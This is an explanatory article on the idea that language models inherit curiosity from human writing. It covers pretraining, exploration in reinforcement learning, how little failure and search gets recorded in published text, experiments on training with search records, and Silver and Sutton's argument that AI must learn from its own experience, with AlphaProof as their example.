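# Human text as inherited curiosity, and the argument that AI must learn from its own experience

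## What does it mean to say that a language model inherits curiosity from human text?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Much of what a language model can do comes from an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people. A good part of that writing exists because somebody wanted to find something out, such as journal papers, recipes, proofs, repair manuals and forum threads about faulty printers. Inherited curiosity is the idea that a model's knowledge, and perhaps its habits of inquiry, come from this recorded exploration. The phrase isn't an established technical term, but the idea has a history in machine learning and developmental psychology. It also bears on the practical question of how far AI systems can get by using what people have already found out.

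### How pretraining works

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. In practice, the system predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words, though most English tokens are close to whole words. To generate text, it picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

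Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers gather a corpus, a fixed collection of text that can run to trillions of tokens, and a training program works through it in a loop:

1. The network receives a document up to some point and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The program looks up the token that really comes next and computes an error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. If the next word is "all", at 44%, the error is about 0.82. If it is "that", at 8%, the error is about 2.53.
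3. The program works out how each of the network's internal numbers, its weights, contributed to the error, and shifts them all slightly so that the right token becomes more probable. (In practice it averages the error over a long stretch of text first.)
4. It moves on and repeats.

The network learns facts even though no step in this loop refers to them. It lowers its error on "The square root of 4 is" by storing some arithmetic, and on "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" by storing some literary history.

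However, the network's guess doesn't affect what comes next. If it guesses "the" and the document has "all", the program discards the guess and continues from "all". *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, uses the standard name for this, teacher forcing. It greatly limits exploration, because the network is never trained on what would have followed from its own guess.

The developers, not the network, also choose the documents. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes the training data of its Olmo models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, lists what went into OLMo 2: web pages, academic papers, mathematical web pages, proofs, encyclopedia articles and computer code. For the web pages, the developers ran an automatic quality classifier and kept the top 10%, so somebody's idea of a good page shaped the data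 before training began.

Pretraining also uses far more text than the later stages. For the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion in a middle stage and 45 billion in everything after that, so pretraining accounts for about 97% of the text. This share doesn't measure pretraining's influence, because the last few billion tokens can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Some of the text also has no human author. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports synthetic mathematics and reasoning in the middle stage. Where other language models generated such text, it presumably still derives indirectly from human writing.

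### Reinforcement learning, exploration and curiosity

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes its situation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward. The learning algorithm then makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The goal is usually to maximise a sum of rewards over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The main difference from pretraining is that the agent's data depend on its own actions. Developers now also use reinforcement learning in a late stage of training language models, where the model attempts mathematics problems, for example, and a program checks the answers.

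Exploration means giving up some immediate reward to learn more. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, use an imaginary shopping assistant to show why an agent needs it. The assistant finds a few good deals on Amazon, so its training makes it visit Amazon more. It then collects more data about Amazon, gets better at using it, earns more reward there, and ends up never looking at other shops, where the prices may be much lower. The crudest solution is to act at random now and then. Better methods direct the agent to situations where it has little experience or its predictions are uncertain.

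In everyday speech, curiosity is a drive to seek information for its own sake. In machine learning, it is a reward that the agent's own program computes for novelty, surprise or learning. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) traces how the definition changed. Early designs rewarded an agent for observations it had failed to predict. An agent like this gets stuck watching television static, because static never becomes predictable. Later designs reward learning progress, the rate at which the prediction error falls. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because its predictions don't improve. An unfamiliar but regular mechanism brings a large reward until the agent has understood it.

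### Other people's exploration

According to the thesis of inherited curiosity, a language model's pretraining data reflects the curiosity of the people who wrote it. They chose what was worth finding out, explored, and wrote down what they found, and developers then trained the model on that writing. The model itself does none of this choosing or exploring during pretraining.

Suppose a chemist wants crystals of a new compound. She tries forty combinations of solvent, temperature and cooling rate, and gets powder or sludge each time. The forty-first works. She publishes the successful method in one sentence, "Dissolve in ethanol at 60 degrees, then cool by two degrees an hour," and leaves the forty failures in her notebook. Later, a language model in pretraining reaches that sentence and assigns most of its probability to the wrong cooling rate, so the training program adjusts its weights.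 After training on enough sentences like this, the model can advise another chemist to cool slowly, though it has never observed a failed attempt.

Yiding Jiang's *The Era of Exploration* (2025) describes pretraining as an "exploration tax" that developers pay up front. (This Jiang is not the lead author of the 2022 paper, which he credits as an inspiration.) He argues that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. A model that never produces a correct proof can't be rewarded for one. If an agent starts with no information, in a world small enough to list in a table, the number of trial runs it needs grows at least in proportion to S × A × H² / ε², where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in a run, and ε the tolerated distance from the best solution. For a language model, S includes every possible beginning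 of a text, so learning from nothing is hopeless in practice. Pretraining gets round this by making sensible continuations likely from the start. The tax in this account is the developer's computing bill, which doesn't include the chemist's forty failures.

A model also inherits her choice of question. She cared about this compound and not another, so the corpus has her answer about it but none to the questions she passed over. People with the time and means to publish are over-represented, and Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of training text. Some of this imbalance seems to show in how models express curiosity. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, compared models with the topic and style of real questions that people in many countries had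 posted on Yahoo! Answers. The models flattened the differences between cultures and came closer to the way people in Western countries ask questions.

### Results, habits and motive

"Inherits" is a metaphor, and it covers three claims that are easy to run together.

The weakest claim is that the model inherits the results of exploration, such as a cooling rate. Hardly anyone disputes this, and everyday use of chatbots confirms it, though a model can't inherit a result this way if nobody wrote it down.

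A stronger claim is that the model inherits habits of exploring. Given a compound that appears in no paper, it would work roughly as a good chemist does, changing one condition at a time, trying the option whose outcome is most in doubt, and stopping when the answer is clear. Amayuelas and colleagues compare two versions of an agent that investigates a new material, and in their view only the second explores with curiosity. The first generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order, and keeps a list of what failed. The second holds several rival hypotheses, predicts what each candidate experiment would show under each of them, and runs the most informative one.

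The stronger claim is hard to test because a model that has only the results of human curiosity can appear to have the habits too. A model that names the right cooling rate on its first attempt looks like a gifted experimenter, but it may only have been trained on a paper that reports the rate. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore insist on separating what an agent already knew from what it learned by interacting. Tasks where prior knowledge is of little use are a better test. On three such tasks in *Failing to Explore*, leading models explored too little and often did worse than simple rules of thumb. So a model can have the results without having the habits, or at least without using them.

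The strongest claim is that the model inherits the motive, the desire to know. The chemist kept going after the thirtieth failure because she wanted the crystals, or perhaps a publication. Pretraining has no counterpart to this. It uses the same error formula for a discovery as for a bus timetable, and it doesn't reward finding anything out. Some kind of drive could still arise during training, but a model's own words are poor evidence of one, because a system that has learned to continue the writing of curious people will produce curious-sounding sentences whether or not it has such a drive.

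A library has results and neither habits nor motive. A toddler is nearly the reverse.

### Where the idea comes from

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, pointed to the distinction between results and habits some years before today's chatbots. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) asked for "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". He was criticizing the practice of building human knowledge into programs by hand. It is less clear whether the same criticism applies to learning from a trillion tokens of human text, since that is also a general method that improves with more computation, the kind of method the essay recommends.

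The fullest statement from machine learning is the 2022 paper by Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette. They write that large models "strive for generality without exploration". They observe that learning algorithms had become very good at fitting whatever data they receive, so the data had become the limit. A fixed corpus is always incomplete and starts to go out of date as soon as it is collected. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem, because its agents mostly explore inside a prebuilt simulator. A shopping assistant could master every page of a simulated web and still fail on a shop with a new layout. Jiang and colleagues therefore distinguish prioritised training, which picks the most useful examples from existing data, from active collection, which gathers data that the learner lacks. Anyone who trains a model on a static corpus assumes that active collection is finished.

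One could object that active collection never stopped, since developers find out where a model is weak and look for text to fix it. Jiang and colleagues accept this and count it as collection too, though a costly kind that is open to human bias. But people still do the exploring, which is split between the chemist and the developer.

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, reached a similar view by studying children. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, describe language models as "imitation engines", efficient means of passing on what people already know. They contrast this with truth-seeking, in which a learner tests its ideas on the world and revises them. In one problem from their experiments, participants had to choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve. The pot works, although the lid is more closely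 associated with coffee. Across problems of this type, children aged three to seven picked the workable object 85% of the time and adults 96%, while the language models did much worse and tended to choose the lid. Those models were of the GPT-3.5 generation, so the scores are out of date. The underlying question is still which abilities a learner can get from other people's records alone and which need contact with the world.

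Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, broadened this into a claim about what large models are. They group them with writing, print, libraries and markets, as ways for people to use information that others have accumulated. On this view, someone who gets help from a model with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Such technologies depend on people first finding things out: "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." Farrell and Shalizi kept to this position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which calls it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

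The two groups differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Jiang and colleagues see the missing exploration as an engineering gap that someone should close. Farrell and colleagues grant that an artificial system could one day seek truth for itself, but they deny that scaling up large models will produce one. Their description fits a model fresh from pretraining very well, but it fits less well once the model has also learned from whether its programs ran and its answers were correct, because those are consequences of its own actions that no writer had recorded.

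David Silver, another leading researcher in reinforcement learning, joined Sutton in directly challenging AI's reliance on this inheritance. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued that human data was nearly exhausted as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and that future systems would have to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

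## How much of human exploration does text record, and can a model learn to explore by reading it?

Silver and Sutton argue that AI needs a new source of data. Whether it does depends partly on what human text contains. The chemist published one sentence about her result and nothing about her forty failed attempts. If most exploration leaves as little record as hers did, a model trained on text could learn many answers but very little about how to find one, because the text records hardly any of the searching.

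### What people leave out

Researchers publish their successes far more often than their failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a sample of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, in which the share with a positive result passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. It also cites evidence that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results (findings of no effect) from experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* gives figures for antidepressant trials: 98% of those with positive results are published, compared with 48% of those with negative results.

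In psychology, Registered Reports provide a rough control group for studying selective publication, because journals agree to publish them before anyone knows the results. Lee cites a comparison in which 96% of ordinary papers had positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. Selective publication may not explain the whole gap, since researchers might choose this format for hypotheses they already doubt.

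Lee argues that a model trained on this literature will overestimate the chance that an experiment works. This hypothesis seems plausible. Lee proposes to test it by asking models to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, but has no results yet.

Even a published study omits most of the work behind it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Storytelling Tax" for what is lost when research that branches and doubles back is presented as a straight line. It estimates the loss from 24,008 runs in which AI agents worked on machine-learning research problems. Failed runs took 90.2% of the money, though this is only a rough guide to human research. Papers also leave out details of the work that succeeded. Experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing the work in 23 machine-learning papers, and the papers fully specified only 45.4%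 of them. So even the weakest claim, that models inherit the results of exploration, is only partly true.

Mathematics has the same problem. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell et al., 2025) discusses the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point of a finite set until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot. Contestants had to show that some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and begins with a line that splits the points roughly in half. Only a handful of contestants found it. Most of the others tried standard tools that don't work here, such as convex hulls. The solution is widely available online, but there is hardly any discussion of why those tools fail.

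Xiang and colleagues write the process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a).

A person starts with a question q, has a series of thoughts z, and then writes the solution steps s and the answer a. The corpus contains q, s and a, but usually not z. During pretraining, a model must therefore predict the halving line directly from the question, although a person would have no reason to draw it before working out how the line moves.

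### Where the search survives

Some writing does record how people reached an answer. In a forum thread, someone describes a printer fault, reports that a new cable changed nothing and a new driver made it worse, and comes back two days later with the fix. Worked solutions to easy problems can also record the process. Xiang and colleagues grant that the steps in a school algebra textbook are more or less the ones a person takes.

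Code revision histories contain successive versions of a program, including changes that the programmers later reversed. But programmers often tidy the history before sharing it, and they leave many of their experiments unsaved. Liu and colleagues rate code repositories as lacking the path of exploration, which seems a little harsh, and software that tracks experiments as partly recording it. Computational notebooks, which mix code with its output, look more promising, but users can rerun or delete parts in any order, so the notebook may no longer show what happened. Laboratory notebooks would be better still, but as *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) points out, hardly anyone outside the research group sees them.

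It is hard to say how much of this material a whole corpus contains, but one count exists for mathematics. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 200,000 random documents from two collections of mathematical web text for places where a writer checks a result or abandons a failing approach. They found few of either.

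### Training on the mistakes

To see whether the missing process matters, researchers can build an artificial corpus that includes it. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, did this for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Take the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target 18. A record of the solution alone has three steps:

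- 74 + 24 = 98, which leaves 36, 44 and 98
- 36 + 44 = 80, which leaves 98 and 80
- 98 − 80 = 18, the target

The search record for the same problem starts with 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30. It then lists four other possible first steps, returns to the first one and tries 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12. A person would notice that 30 − 12 = 18, but the search program works through the possibilities level by level, so it records the pair and continues. It passes over two more pairs that are one subtraction away from 18, then moves to another branch.

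Twelve simple search strategies produced 500,000 records like this one, of which only 57% reached the target. Gandhi and colleagues trained a network with 250 million weights on these records and an identical one on correct solutions to all 500,000 problems. The network trained on search records solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the one trained on solutions, even though the search records contained far fewer correct answers. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the search-trained network also solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the twelve strategies could solve.

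The comparison gave the search-trained model one advantage. It could try many combinations within a single answer, while the model trained on solutions got one attempt. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gave both kinds of model the same computing budget, so the model trained on solutions could make many independent attempts and succeed if any of them was right. It consistently beat the search-trained model on Countdown but did worse on Sudoku, where the search goes much deeper.

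Copying seems to be the main reason for the Countdown result. The search-trained model tended to struggle on the same problems as the program whose records it had learned from, and enlarging it from 3 million to 144 million weights didn't help. The solutions-only model had no recorded strategy to follow and found more direct routes. But after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the search-trained model rose to nearly 70% on problems it had already met, well above the original program's 57%. The solutions-only model improved on its first attempts, but its answers became less varied, so further attempts helped little.

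Recorded search therefore looks more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning than as a model's whole training. The equal-budget test also relies on guesses being quick to check. A computer can verify sixty-four guesses at a number puzzle almost instantly, whereas the chemist needs a day in the laboratory to test each guess.

### Exploring something new

Countdown has fixed rules, and the searcher can work everything out by calculation, but exploration usually means acting in a world one doesn't yet understand. Two older experiments tested whether a network can learn to do that from records alone.

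Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded whole learning histories. In one of their tasks, an agent starts in the middle of a dark room of 9 by 9 squares. It knows its own position but not the location of the goal, and it has 20 steps before the next attempt begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning program wanders at first and after many attempts walks straight to the goal. Laskin and colleagues saved 2,000 such histories, from first fumblings to mastery, and trained a network to predict each next action from the preceding history. The error was the same as in pretraining, with actions in place of words:

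−Σ log P(aₜ | history up to t).

Then they froze the weights and put the network in tasks from the same family. It explored, remembered from one attempt to the next where the reward had been, and improved. A harder version, with an invisible key and an invisible door, had 6,561 possible tasks. Fewer than 2,000 of them had appeared in training, yet the network came close to the best possible score on tasks that were mostly new to it.

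This works because the actions in a learning history gradually get better. To predict the next action well, the network has to infer how the learner will improve on what it has done so far. Its input must include several attempts for this, and near-optimal learning appeared only when the input covered two to four. A control experiment supports this explanation, because the same kind of network failed to explore in most of the tasks when Laskin and colleagues trained it only on expert runs.

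Published science resembles the expert runs more than the learning histories, which weakens the idea that models learn to explore from papers. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) also notes that training on learning histories can require thousands of separately trained learners, and that the ability to learn within a task can fade as training continues.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) give more reason for optimism in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They address the well-known objection that a system that only observes can learn which things go together, but not which causes which. They reply that a text can describe an intervention. The forum user who swapped the cable and reported the outcome ran an experiment, and later readers can still learn from it as one.

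They tested this with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from round to round. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned to imitate the expert from records in which D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, D was often the strongest influence on E. The network ran its own experiments, found the link and came close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simple shortcuts, such as repeating whichever action had coincided with the highest value. When there were ten variables and a cue marked five as relevant, the network also learned to experiment only on those five, even when the combination was new to it.

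Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. In their game, one feature (colour, shape or texture) determines which object earns a reward, and the player can alter objects to find out which feature it is. After seeing four example games that covered two of the features, the model handled the third correctly, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar features. So the model had learned something useful from pretraining, but it needed a good demonstration to use it. This is consistent with *Failing to Explore*, in which much newer models did poorly.

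### Habits in ordinary text

Programs wrote most of the records in these experiments. The 2025 study by Gandhi and colleagues comes closer to human text. It used two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that were about equally bad at Countdown. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

The researchers traced the difference to four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often before reinforcement learning began, so the training had more to strengthen, which fits Jiang's argument.

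To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers briefly trained Llama on sample Countdown attempts that showed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen. Samples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked just as well. When the samples contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at around 30 to 35%, so writing more did not by itself explain the improvement.

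For the last experiment, the team went back to mathematical web pages and selected some rich in the four habits and, as a control, some with little sign of them. A larger language model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, and Llama then trained on one set or the other. Each set had only 8.3 million tokens, compared with trillions in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, Llama again matched Qwen if it had trained on the habit-rich pages, but improved little if it had trained on the control pages. The rewriting makes the evidence somewhat less direct, but it can't easily explain the difference, because both sets were rewritten. Human text seems to contain enough of these habits to matter, at least after someone has concentrated them.

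Models also pick up some of this without special selection. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, had credited reinforcement learning with producing reflection. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the company Essential AI looked for it earlier, in versions of OLMo 2 saved during pretraining. They gave each version a piece of faulty reasoning followed by the word "Wait," and checked whether it recovered. In 154 of 240 combinations of model version and test, the model corrected one of its own mistakes at least once, and versions with more pretraining recovered more often.

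"At least once" is an easy standard to meet, though, and "Wait," is a strong hint. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that, without any hint, a pretrained model reconsiders its work on mathematics problems at a rate of about 0.6%. This is roughly what one would expect, since the text it learned from rarely shows people reconsidering their work.

A brief later stage of training may not be enough for a model with no trace of the habit. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, a 2025 paper on protein sequences, reports that models learned to correct themselves when their pretraining data contained errors followed by corrections. Adding such examples only after pretraining had a negligible effect. Llama did learn from a short later stage, perhaps because it had already picked up some of the habit from human text.

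### Putting the dead ends back

If the process is missing from the text, developers can try to reconstruct it. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats web text as a compressed version of the thinking behind it, and has a model write out that thinking for use in training. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) applies a similar method. One model writes passages of reasoning that lead from one part of a document to the next, and a second model trains on the expanded document. The second model then predicts unseen text better than a model trained on rephrasings. Some of the gain may come from knowledge that the writing model already had. Such passages also can't fully restore the original process, because the model writing them knows what comes next in the document. It can invent a sensible route to "cool by two degrees an hour", but it can't recover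 what happened in the chemist's other forty attempts.

Real failures are more informative, and chemistry has many of them. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on both successful and unsuccessful reactions. The failures helped most when successes were scarce. In one dataset, the model learned from as few as 20 successful reactions and at least 40 times as many failures.

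A record of earlier failures has mixed effects on an agent doing a research task. Liu and colleagues gave one agent a conventional write-up of an existing solution to a machine-learning problem, and another agent the solution plus a record of what earlier agents had tried. On all five problems, the agent with the record made a useful first move sooner. On one, it took up a productive idea after 9 minutes, while the other agent took six and a half hours to reach the same idea. But on two of the five, the agent with the record finished behind because it kept to the recorded approaches while the other agent invented a new one. When Liu and colleagues repeated those two problems with an older, weaker model, the agent with the record won both. Five problems are a small sample, but the pattern resembles Qin's result for Countdown: a record of someone else's search helps a learner that would otherwise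 struggle, and can hold back one that could do better alone.

Records of this kind may become more common. Researchers who work with AI agents already leave much of their trial and error in the conversation logs, and *Symposium* (2026) proposes that communities of research agents store negative results and dead ends in a shared history. But such a history would record less human exploration as the agents do more of the work themselves.

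### Results, habits and motive again

Going by the publication figures, models inherit a skewed sample of people's results, with many successes and little about the conditions under which things fail. A model trained on that sample could give the right cooling rate but be unable to predict how small a deviation from it would cause a failure.

The training experiments mainly concern habits, and they are good evidence that a network can learn habits of exploration from records without exploring during training. The evidence is weaker for human text, because most of the successful records were complete and uniform, and covered thousands of versions of one small task. Ordinary text contains some checking and backtracking, but these are habits of careful reasoning, which a person can practise without running experiments. There is less evidence that models learn from ordinary text how to choose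 the most informative experiment or when to stop, which were the habits that distinguished the good chemist.

The researchers supplied the goal every time, whether it was the number 18, a square in a dark room or a variable to maximise, so no model could choose to pursue something else. Better records might not reveal much about motive either. A notebook with all forty failures would show that the chemist kept going after the thirtieth, but it probably wouldn't show why.

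## What do Silver and Sutton argue?

Even a complete record of the chemist's forty failures would end where she stopped. Silver and Sutton want AI systems to continue from there by running their own experiments. Their short paper, a preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, contains no new experiments. It argues for a change of direction in AI research, and some steps of the argument are much stronger than others.

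### The argument in five steps

1. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will.
2. Progress from supervised learning on human data alone is slowing. (Supervised learning is training on examples of the right output. Pretraining is one form of it.)
3. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people now understand, so existing human data can't contain them.
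4. Synthetic data, meaning data that a program generates, won't fill the gap if the procedure for making it is fixed, because an improving system soon outgrows it.
5. Further progress therefore needs data that get better as the system gets better. An agent can produce such data by acting in an environment and observing what follows, which Silver and Sutton call experience.

The claims that data are running out and that progress is slowing are empirical. The first is only about data that could improve a strong system, so it can be true even as the web grows. A million new hotel reviews, for example, won't help a model with mathematics. Silver and Sutton describe the slowdown as demonstrable but cite no measurement of it. Their claim is only about progress from supervised learning alone. Developers had already begun to add reinforcement learning when they wrote, so models could keep improving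 quickly without contradicting the claim.

The claim about new discoveries is mostly conceptual. Nobody has written down an undiscovered theorem, so no corpus contains one. But a model trained on existing text might still find one, for example by combining two known results that nobody had put together. Whether models can do this is an empirical question, and the paper isn't consistent about it. Near the start, Silver and Sutton write that imitation in isolation "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics. Later they write that agents built around human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This much stronger claim doesn't follow from the absence of new theorems in old text.

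Silver and Sutton's claim that a system will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data depends partly on what counts as fixed. If a model invents practice problems and attempts them, a checker throws out the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest before inventing harder problems, the procedure isn't fixed, and Silver and Sutton would probably call it experience. How soon a system outgrows a fixed procedure is still an empirical question.

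Silver and Sutton argue that AI must learn from its own experience largely by ruling out alternatives, but they don't rule out all of them. People continue to write and experiment, and a better training method might learn more from existing text. So their conclusion also needs direct evidence that learning from experience works.

### What the new agents would be like

The paper proposes four changes. Imagine that the chemist hands her problem to an agent that controls a small robotic laboratory.

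The agent would have one long stream of experience, whereas a typical chatbot handles one conversation at a time and carries little or nothing over to the next. The laboratory agent would work for months, remember what it had tried, and sometimes take steps that bring no immediate benefit, such as spending a week studying how the compound dissolves. Silver and Sutton's own example is a health assistant that tracks a user's sleep and activity through wearable devices and adjusts its advice to long-term trends.

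It would also act and observe in ways other than conversation. Silver and Sutton mention running code, operating a computer through its ordinary screen, reading environmental sensors and controlling a telescope or a robotic arm. Some of this had already begun in 2025. Models first learned to use software tools from human examples, and later from the results of running their own code.

Its rewards would be grounded, which means that they measure what an action brings about. Developers often reward a language model according to a person's opinion of its answer, before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. An expert who reads a cake recipe and approves of it is prejudging, whereas someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is providing a grounded reward. Both are human feedback, so the distinction isn't between people and instruments. The trouble with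 prejudgement is that an agent can't learn a strategy that its judges undervalue. If a reviewer believes that slow cooling is a waste of time, the laboratory agent loses reward for proposing the method that would have worked. (To keep grounded rewards in line with what users want, the paper sketches a reward that adjusts to their feedback.)

Finally, the agent would plan in terms of experience, using a learned world model to predict what its actions will cause. A health assistant could predict how recommending a local gym would change a user's heart rate and sleep, compare that with the predicted effect of recommending a podcast, and correct the model when a prediction turned out wrong. Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thinking and expect systems to discover more efficient ones. They concede that this could make the systems harder to interpret.

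### The agent from 5,000 years ago

Silver and Sutton support their proposal about planning with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of animism, the belief that things have spirits. An agent trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. People had to form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles to get from each way of thinking to the next. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent trained on today's thought will also inherit today's errors, and that without contact with the world it will become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

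The argument works well against a system rewarded for agreeing with experts, since it would lose reward for being right before the experts were. It is less convincing about text in general, because modern text contains many experimental results. Albert Einstein arrived at special relativity in 1905 without running experiments, using theories and findings that other people had published. Somebody had to do the experiments, as Silver and Sutton insist, but someone else can revise the theory. Lampinen and colleagues similarly argued that a reader can learn causes from a written account of an intervention.

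The paper's last example is an agent from 50 years ago that reasons in terms of quantum mechanics. This is an odd choice, because physicists still reason that way.

### Three periods

Silver and Sutton place their proposal in a short history of AI. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning programs mastered backgammon, Go, chess, poker and many video games, often by playing against themselves (self-play). These were closed problems with exact rules and a clear reward, and the methods didn't carry over to the open-ended problems of ordinary life.

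In the era of human data that followed, language models could do a little of almost everything, and researchers largely put the older methods aside. Silver and Sutton explain this much as Jiang does with his exploration tax. They say human data gave models strong priors, which are what a learner starts with before it gathers experience in a task, and these reduced the need to explore. But they think the field lost something valuable, an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, had found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

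Silver and Sutton argue that the coming era of experience will combine AlphaZero's capacity for discovery with the breadth of language models. Their history of the field is simplified, and they label the accompanying chart of roughly how much effort went into reinforcement learning as a sketch.

### AlphaProof

The paper's main evidence that the transition has begun is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean. Lean is a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with Lean.

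This leaves out a good deal of human data. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, a paper of which Silver is a co-author, describe the whole training process:

1. A network with 3 billion weights learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It then learned to imitate human experts from about 300,000 examples, each of which paired the state of an unfinished proof with the step that a person took next.
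3. A separate language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, about 80 million in all. Even a bad translation was useful, because it was still a statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.
4. AlphaProof attempted these problems. Lean checked the attempts, and the network learned from the proofs and disproofs that succeeded.

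The reward in the last stage was −1 for every step, so shorter proofs scored higher. If a proof split into one part that needed three steps and another that needed seven, the score from that point was −7, the score of the longer part, rather than −10, the total for both. This encouraged AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty. Its results on problems it had not trained on improved steadily during this stage, well beyond its results after the imitation stage.

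At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) notes that people first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and that some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

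AlphaProof spent much of that time learning. For each of its three problems, it practised for two or three days on variations, such as simpler or more general versions, until it could prove the original. It was learning from experience with the specific problem it had to solve, which is close to what Silver and Sutton want from agents in general.

AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that experience can take a system far beyond the human proofs it started with. But its first two training stages used human text and human proofs, so it isn't evidence that experience can replace them. People also supplied the questions, a million problems that somebody had thought worth asking. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems draw on a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematicians also invent new ones, and that nobody yet knows how to give a system a sense of what is interesting.

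### The bitter lesson

Sutton had drawn a similar conclusion from the history of AI six years earlier, in *The Bitter Lesson*. He sees the same pattern throughout the field. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually somebody overtakes them with search or learning, general methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

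Sutton gives four cases. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of chess. Search also succeeded in Go about twenty years later, and self-play was important there. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by hand.

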